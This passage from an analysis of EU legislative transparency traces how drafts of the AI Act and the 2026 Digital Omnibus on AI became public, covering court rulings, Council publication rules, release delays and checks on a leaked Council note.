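| An institution released it late | The trilogue tables for the 2026 amending law | The Parliament's public register |
| Outsiders know it only from a leak | The Spanish Presidency's draft of early November 2023 | Quotations in the press, checked against later texts |

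A document can move from one row to another. For example, the Presidency's note of 24 November 2023 was initially restricted, but anyone can now download it.

Written messages can also disappear. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has urged the Commission to keep text and instant messages between its members and ministers or heads of government, including messages set to delete automatically. If a minister texted a commissioner in November 2023 to ask for a higher threshold, that message may no longer exist.

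### How the gaps bias conclusions

The third recital of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, refers to "the effective, simple and uniform application", where the Commission's proposal had "the effective application of the relevant rules". The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), dated 19 March, has the same three adjectives as the adopted law. A Council of the EU compromise text of 12 February already has "effective and simple", so the Parliament can be credited only with "uniform". Without the Council text, a reader would credit the Parliament with both new words.

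This mistake credits the wrong institution with the word "simple" and dates the word five weeks too late. The word may predate even the February document, since that is the second Presidency compromise text and the first is harder to find. The mistake is harmless here, but it is easy to make with a concept that matters.

The drafting record for the AI Act is biased mostly towards the Parliament, which publishes its members' amendments under their names. The Council's redrafts are harder to get, and the Commission's part in the chapter on general-purpose AI is even harder to see.

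Ideas that negotiators dropped are the hardest to trace. The Council of the EU's third compromise text on the 2026 law, dated 5 March, included a recital warning that biased fitness and wellness apps could give people skewed health guidance. The warning is in neither the February text nor the adopted law, so comparing the proposal with the result would not reveal it. If one government raises an idea by phone and another rejects it the same afternoon, no draft will contain it. Loss of control does not appear in the Council's public papers from before December 2023, but a government may still have raised it by then.

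Leaked drafts probably over-represent the disputed parts of a law, because people have most reason to leak a draft when they dislike something in it.

### The rules on access to drafts

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. An institution may withhold a document if it has not yet decided the matter and release would seriously undermine its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. Most disputes over access to legislative drafts are about this exception.

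The European Ombudsman's inquiry into trilogues opened in May 2015 and ended in July 2016, according to the case record (European Ombudsman, *Disclosure, by the European Parliament, Council of the EU and European Commission*). Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, asked the institutions to publish the dates and summary agendas of trilogues, both legislators' positions and the names of the decision-makers present. She accepted that documents tracking the main stages could stay unpublished during the talks, but asked for their release as soon as possible afterwards (European Ombudsman, *Ombudsman calls for more trilogues transparency*, 2016). That timing suits historians better than citizens who want to influence a law. Access Info Europe, a campaign group, pointed out that the proposals were not binding.

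The Council circulated O'Reilly's decision on transparency as a restricted document, marked LIMITE, and had to issue a correction. The correction, Council of the EU's *Decision of the European Ombudsman setting out proposals following her strategic inquiry* (2016), stated that the decision should not have had the marking.

Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, asked the Parliament for four-column documents from ongoing negotiations. The Parliament withheld the fourth column, which contains the compromise text, and the General Court annulled that refusal in *De Capitani v Parliament* in 2018. The Court reasoned that the law aims at the widest possible access, so institutions must interpret the exceptions strictly. An institution therefore has to explain how releasing a particular document would specifically and actually harm its decision-making. The harm must be substantial,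 and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical. The Court did not accept the column's provisional nature as a reason to withhold it, since anyone who asks for a draft knows that it may change. The European Ombudsman later took the judgment to imply public access to all four columns.

**The Council's own rules.** In a 2018 policy paper, the Council of the EU's secretariat cited the judgment as one reason to review how it publishes documents. The result, two years later, was Council of the EU's *Strengthening legislative transparency* (2020), note 9493/20. Under this note the Council publishes:

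- its initial negotiating mandate
- the trilogue table with each institution's initial position, but "not compromise proposals"
- progress reports to the ambassadors, unless a delegation objects
- the final outcome of the negotiations, once the ambassadors have examined it
- the "offer letter", which tells the Parliament what text the Council will accept

The list does not include Presidency compromise texts sent to working parties, the fourth column, or revised mandates. An earlier Council of the EU draft stated that the new rules would not affect the practice for revising mandates. Leaving out revised mandates is a serious omission for the AI Act, because the ambassadors revised the Council's mandate in July, September and October 2023. A researcher who compares the general approach of December 2022 with the final Act could easily mistake a concession that governments approved in July 2023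 for one the Parliament won in December 2023.

O'Reilly welcomed the new rules in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman welcomes steps to make EU law making more accessible* (2020). A commentator for Agence Europe was less impressed, writing that the Council already published its mandates and that the rule on progress reports risked giving every delegation a kind of veto.

The note covers what the Council publishes on its own initiative, while the 2018 judgment concerns what an institution must release on request, so the two do not conflict. The fourth column usually becomes public only if someone requests it.

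**Working papers.** De Capitani next asked for documents that a Council working group had exchanged while amending the directive on companies' annual financial statements. He won again in *De Capitani v Council* (General Court of the European Union, 2023). According to the court's press release, *The Council must grant access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), none of the Council's grounds showed a concrete and actual risk to the legislative process.

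### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A third case, the General Court of the European Union's *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025), tested the same rules on a more sensitive subject. In March 2023, De Capitani requested 33 working papers from several legislative procedures. The Council released 27 in full and three in part, and refused three. The case concerns two of the refused papers, which collected governments' comments on proposed asylum laws.

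The Council argued that these comments would reveal the trade-offs that governments had requested or accepted, and so weaken its negotiating position with the Parliament. It added in court that experts had made the comments early, without political commitment, and that some governments had later changed their minds. The Court replied that a subject's political importance does not by itself justify a refusal. It also agreed with Finland that the Council's reasons could apply to any paper collecting governments' positions on a sensitive law. France offered more detailed reasons at the hearing, but the Court disregarded them because the Council had not included them in its decision.

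The Court annulled the refusal, but De Capitani lost two broader arguments. He claimed that the EU treaties now override the exception for legislative documents, but the Court held that institutions can still use that exception in duly justified cases. He also wanted the Council to put the papers it had given him in its public register, but the Court held that the right of access does not include a right to publication. A document that one person has obtained may therefore still be missing from the register.

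The judgment also came too late to affect the asylum debate. The two institutions adopted the laws in May 2024, the Council made both papers public that September, and the Court ruled in October 2025. For historians, the September release may matter more than the judgment. The Council relied on a provision of its Rules of Procedure that it applied once the laws had passed. The AI Act also passed in 2024, so a request for the comments the 18 governments sent to the Slovenian Presidency, or for the answers to the November 2023 questionnaires, should have a better chance now than during the talks.

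The Council's worry has some merit, even from a researcher's point of view. If experts expect outsiders to read their first comments within weeks, they may prefer to make them by phone. A document that a historian could have obtained after two years would then never exist. It is hard to know how often this happens, but the risk is a reason not to judge openness only by the number of documents released.

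The Commission's papers may have become harder to obtain. The Commission revised its Rules of Procedure in December 2024, and Article 19's *Transparency Coalition Letter to Ombudsman* (2025) says the revision "drastically undermines transparency in access to documents". The signatories are transparency campaign groups, and they mention that the revision already faces legal challenges. The change matters for the AI Act because the most useful missing draft, the text of 19 November 2023, is the Commission's own.

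### The 2026 amending law as a test

The Digital Omnibus on AI went from proposal to law in less than eight months, under the 2020 transparency rules and after most of these judgments. The dates in the table come from the documents and from a timeline by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

| Document | Date | How outsiders can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 19 November 2025 | Official publication |
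| First Presidency compromise text, 5638/26 | By 12 February 2026 | The second text gives its number |
| Second compromise text, 6245/26 | 12 February | Council's website, despite the LIMITE marking |
| Third compromise text, 6963/26 | 5 March | Council's website, despite the LIMITE marking |
| Council's initial mandate, 7322/26 | 13 March | The 2020 rules provide for publication |
| Parliament's committee report | 19 March | Official publication, with a copy on the Dutch Senate's website |
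| Parliament's mandate | 26 March | Official publication |
| Four-column document | 15 April | A press report only |
| Revised Council mandate with a four-column document, 8260/26 | 17 April | A leak |
| Four-column documents for two trilogues | 28 April and 6 May | Parliament's register, after a request |
| Agreed text, 9247/26 | 13 May | Council's website, with the offer letter |
| Final text, PE-CONS 30/26 | 18 June | Official publication |

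A researcher can download the Presidency's successive redrafts and see what changed, because bold underlining marks differences from the previous version. But the copies do not show when the Council made them public, so they may not have been available during the negotiations.

Trilogue tables were still hard to get during the talks. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* describes a table of 15 April that its journalists had seen. The table in the leaked mandate is time-stamped 13:09 on 17 April and includes the outcome of a technical meeting the day before. The negotiators' working text therefore went through at least two versions in two days, and neither was officially public at the time.

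The official release came in response to requests from De Capitani, who now asks both institutions for trilogue papers every few weeks. The Parliament registered his request on 15 June, which De Capitani (2026) described as his 27th since March 2023. It extended its deadline on 6 July and replied on 29 July, two days after the amending law entered into force, that it was putting the tables for 28 April and 6 May in its register. The Council had answered a parallel request on 23 July, so its copies may have come out slightly earlier.

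The Digital Markets Act of 2022 is the best earlier comparison for judging whether the delay has shrunk. According to *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2023), by the German transparency group LobbyControl, a table leaked on 3 February 2022, and the group asked the Parliament for the latest version on 7 February. The Parliament took 73 days to give a proper answer and did so only once there was a deal, according to FragDenStaat's *EU Ombudsman condemns EU Parliament for delayed FOI responses* (2023). The European Ombudsman suggested that the Parliament consider publishing such tables without waiting for requests.

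| | Digital Markets Act, 2022 | Digital Omnibus on AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From request to answer | 73 days | 44 days |
| From trilogue to release of the table | About 11 weeks | 12 and 13 weeks |
| Release before the deal | No | No |

The Parliament has become faster at answering, and an earlier request in 2026, described in *Agendas and legislative preparatory documents* (De Capitani, 2026), took about as long, at 45 days. But the tables were no newer when they came out. Part of that delay arose because De Capitani asked five weeks after the deal. Asking sooner would hardly have helped, though, because the law gives an institution 15 working days to reply, and the deal came only eight days after the trilogue of 28 April.

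The AI Act's tables are not in this comparison because the copies online have no release dates. The wait for the agreed text has become shorter. The ambassadors approved the AI Act's final wording eight weeks after the deal of December 2023, and in the meantime scholars had to work from leaks. In 2026, the Council of the EU released the agreed text on 13 May, a week after that year's deal, and cited the 2020 note as the reason. The 2026 law is much shorter than the AI Act, which may explain the shorter wait better than any new openness.

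### General-purpose AI in the 2026 drafts

The leaked note of 17 April lists five political issues for the next trilogue, none of which concerns systemic risk. One concerns general-purpose AI. The others are a ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, the overlap with product safety laws, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the deadline for national test environments.

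The dispute over general-purpose AI was about who enforces the rules when one company makes both a model and the system built on it, such as a chatbot. The Commission proposed that its AI Office alone supervise such systems, and the Council agreed. The Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in if the Office did not act. The Council of the EU note also explains a redraft of the Office's powers in Articles 75 to 75e. The Council's mandate had given the Office a list of specific powers plus any others that national authorities had. Under the new wording, the Office "steps into the shoes" of a national authority, within limits set by the articles.

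These changes affected who applies the concept of general-purpose AI, and the note does not propose to redefine it. A keyword search for "general-purpose AI" would still return many rows of the table, since Articles 75 to 75e alone take up rows 149a to 149bf. The number of hits would be a poor guide to whether the concept had changed.

### How to authenticate a leaked draft

The copy of note 8260/26 has the watermark of Table.Briefings, a news service, on every page. Readers can check whether such a copy is genuine in several ways, most of which work better as time passes.

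**Document numbers.** The cover of a Council document has a main number and a series of subject codes, each with what appears to be a running count for the year. The codes on the leaked note fit between those on official documents about the same law:

| Subject code | 12 February, official | 5 March, official | 17 April, leaked | 13 May, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPL | 11 | 24 | 63 | 99 |
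| ANTICI | 18 | 29 | 68 | 102 |
| DATAPROTECT | 40 | 72 | 122 | 157 |
| CYBER | 55 | 97 | 164 | 224 |
| TELECOM | 62 | 101 | 169 | 230 |
| CODEC | 210 | 365 | 688 | 907 |

A forger in April could have copied the layout of the March document, but would have had to guess six numbers that the later May document does not contradict. Plausible numbers are fairly easy to guess, so this is only moderate evidence that the leaked document is authentic. A document from the same week provides a stricter test. The Austrian Parliament's database entry *Meeting of the Antici Group (Simplification)* (2026) lists Council document 8261/26, which has the next number after the leaked document and concerns another proposal from the same package.

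That neighbouring document is dated 14 April, three days before the leaked note, even though the note has the lower number. The official papers show the same pattern, so this is less suspicious than it looks. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text of 18 June, has lower subject codes than the letter of 13 May. Staff probably reserve numbers before they finish a document.

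A genuine note refers to meetings and papers that other sources can confirm. The leaked note mentions a discussion on 1 April in the Antici Group (Simplification), the working party in charge of the file. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026), the public agenda for that day, lists the AI proposal as its first item. The note also gives 28 April as the date of a trilogue, and the Parliament later released a table for that date.

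Agendas can also help researchers identify withheld documents. A Council of the EU agenda for the sister proposal lists working papers such as WK 7178/26, which delegates can open on an internal portal. An outsider can't read the paper there but can quote its number when requesting access.

The strongest evidence is that the leaked note matches details that only became public later. In the note, the Presidency proposed a narrower definition of "safety component" and a way to switch off parts of the AI Act where a product safety law already has similar requirements. Both ideas are in the agreed text of 13 May. The Presidency also offered, as a fallback, to treat the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, differently from other product laws. That regulation appears in the title of the final law but not in that of the proposal.

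A perfect match with the finished law would be less convincing, because anyone can copy a finished law and backdate it. The best next step would be to compare the leaked table row by row with the official one for 28 April. Most rows that negotiators had marked green should match.

The leaked note dates the Parliament's plenary vote to 25 March, and its next paragraph places the first trilogue on 26 March, "shortly after the vote". The European Parliament (2026) gives 26 March as the date of the vote in its own adopted text, so the note is wrong. This does not make it a forgery, because official documents contain plenty of such slips, including the wrong proposal number on the Slovenian Presidency's 2021 cover. An error in something every insider would know, such as the name of the lead committee, would be more worrying.

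A genuine leak can mislead readers about what the negotiators agreed. The Parliament warned De Capitani that the fourth column "cannot be considered as agreed" and that people should read each table with the meeting's agenda. In the leaked April note, the Commission would switch off overlapping requirements through implementing acts. By 13 May these had become delegated acts, which the Parliament can block. A journalist who reported the April version as the deal would have described the law incorrectly.
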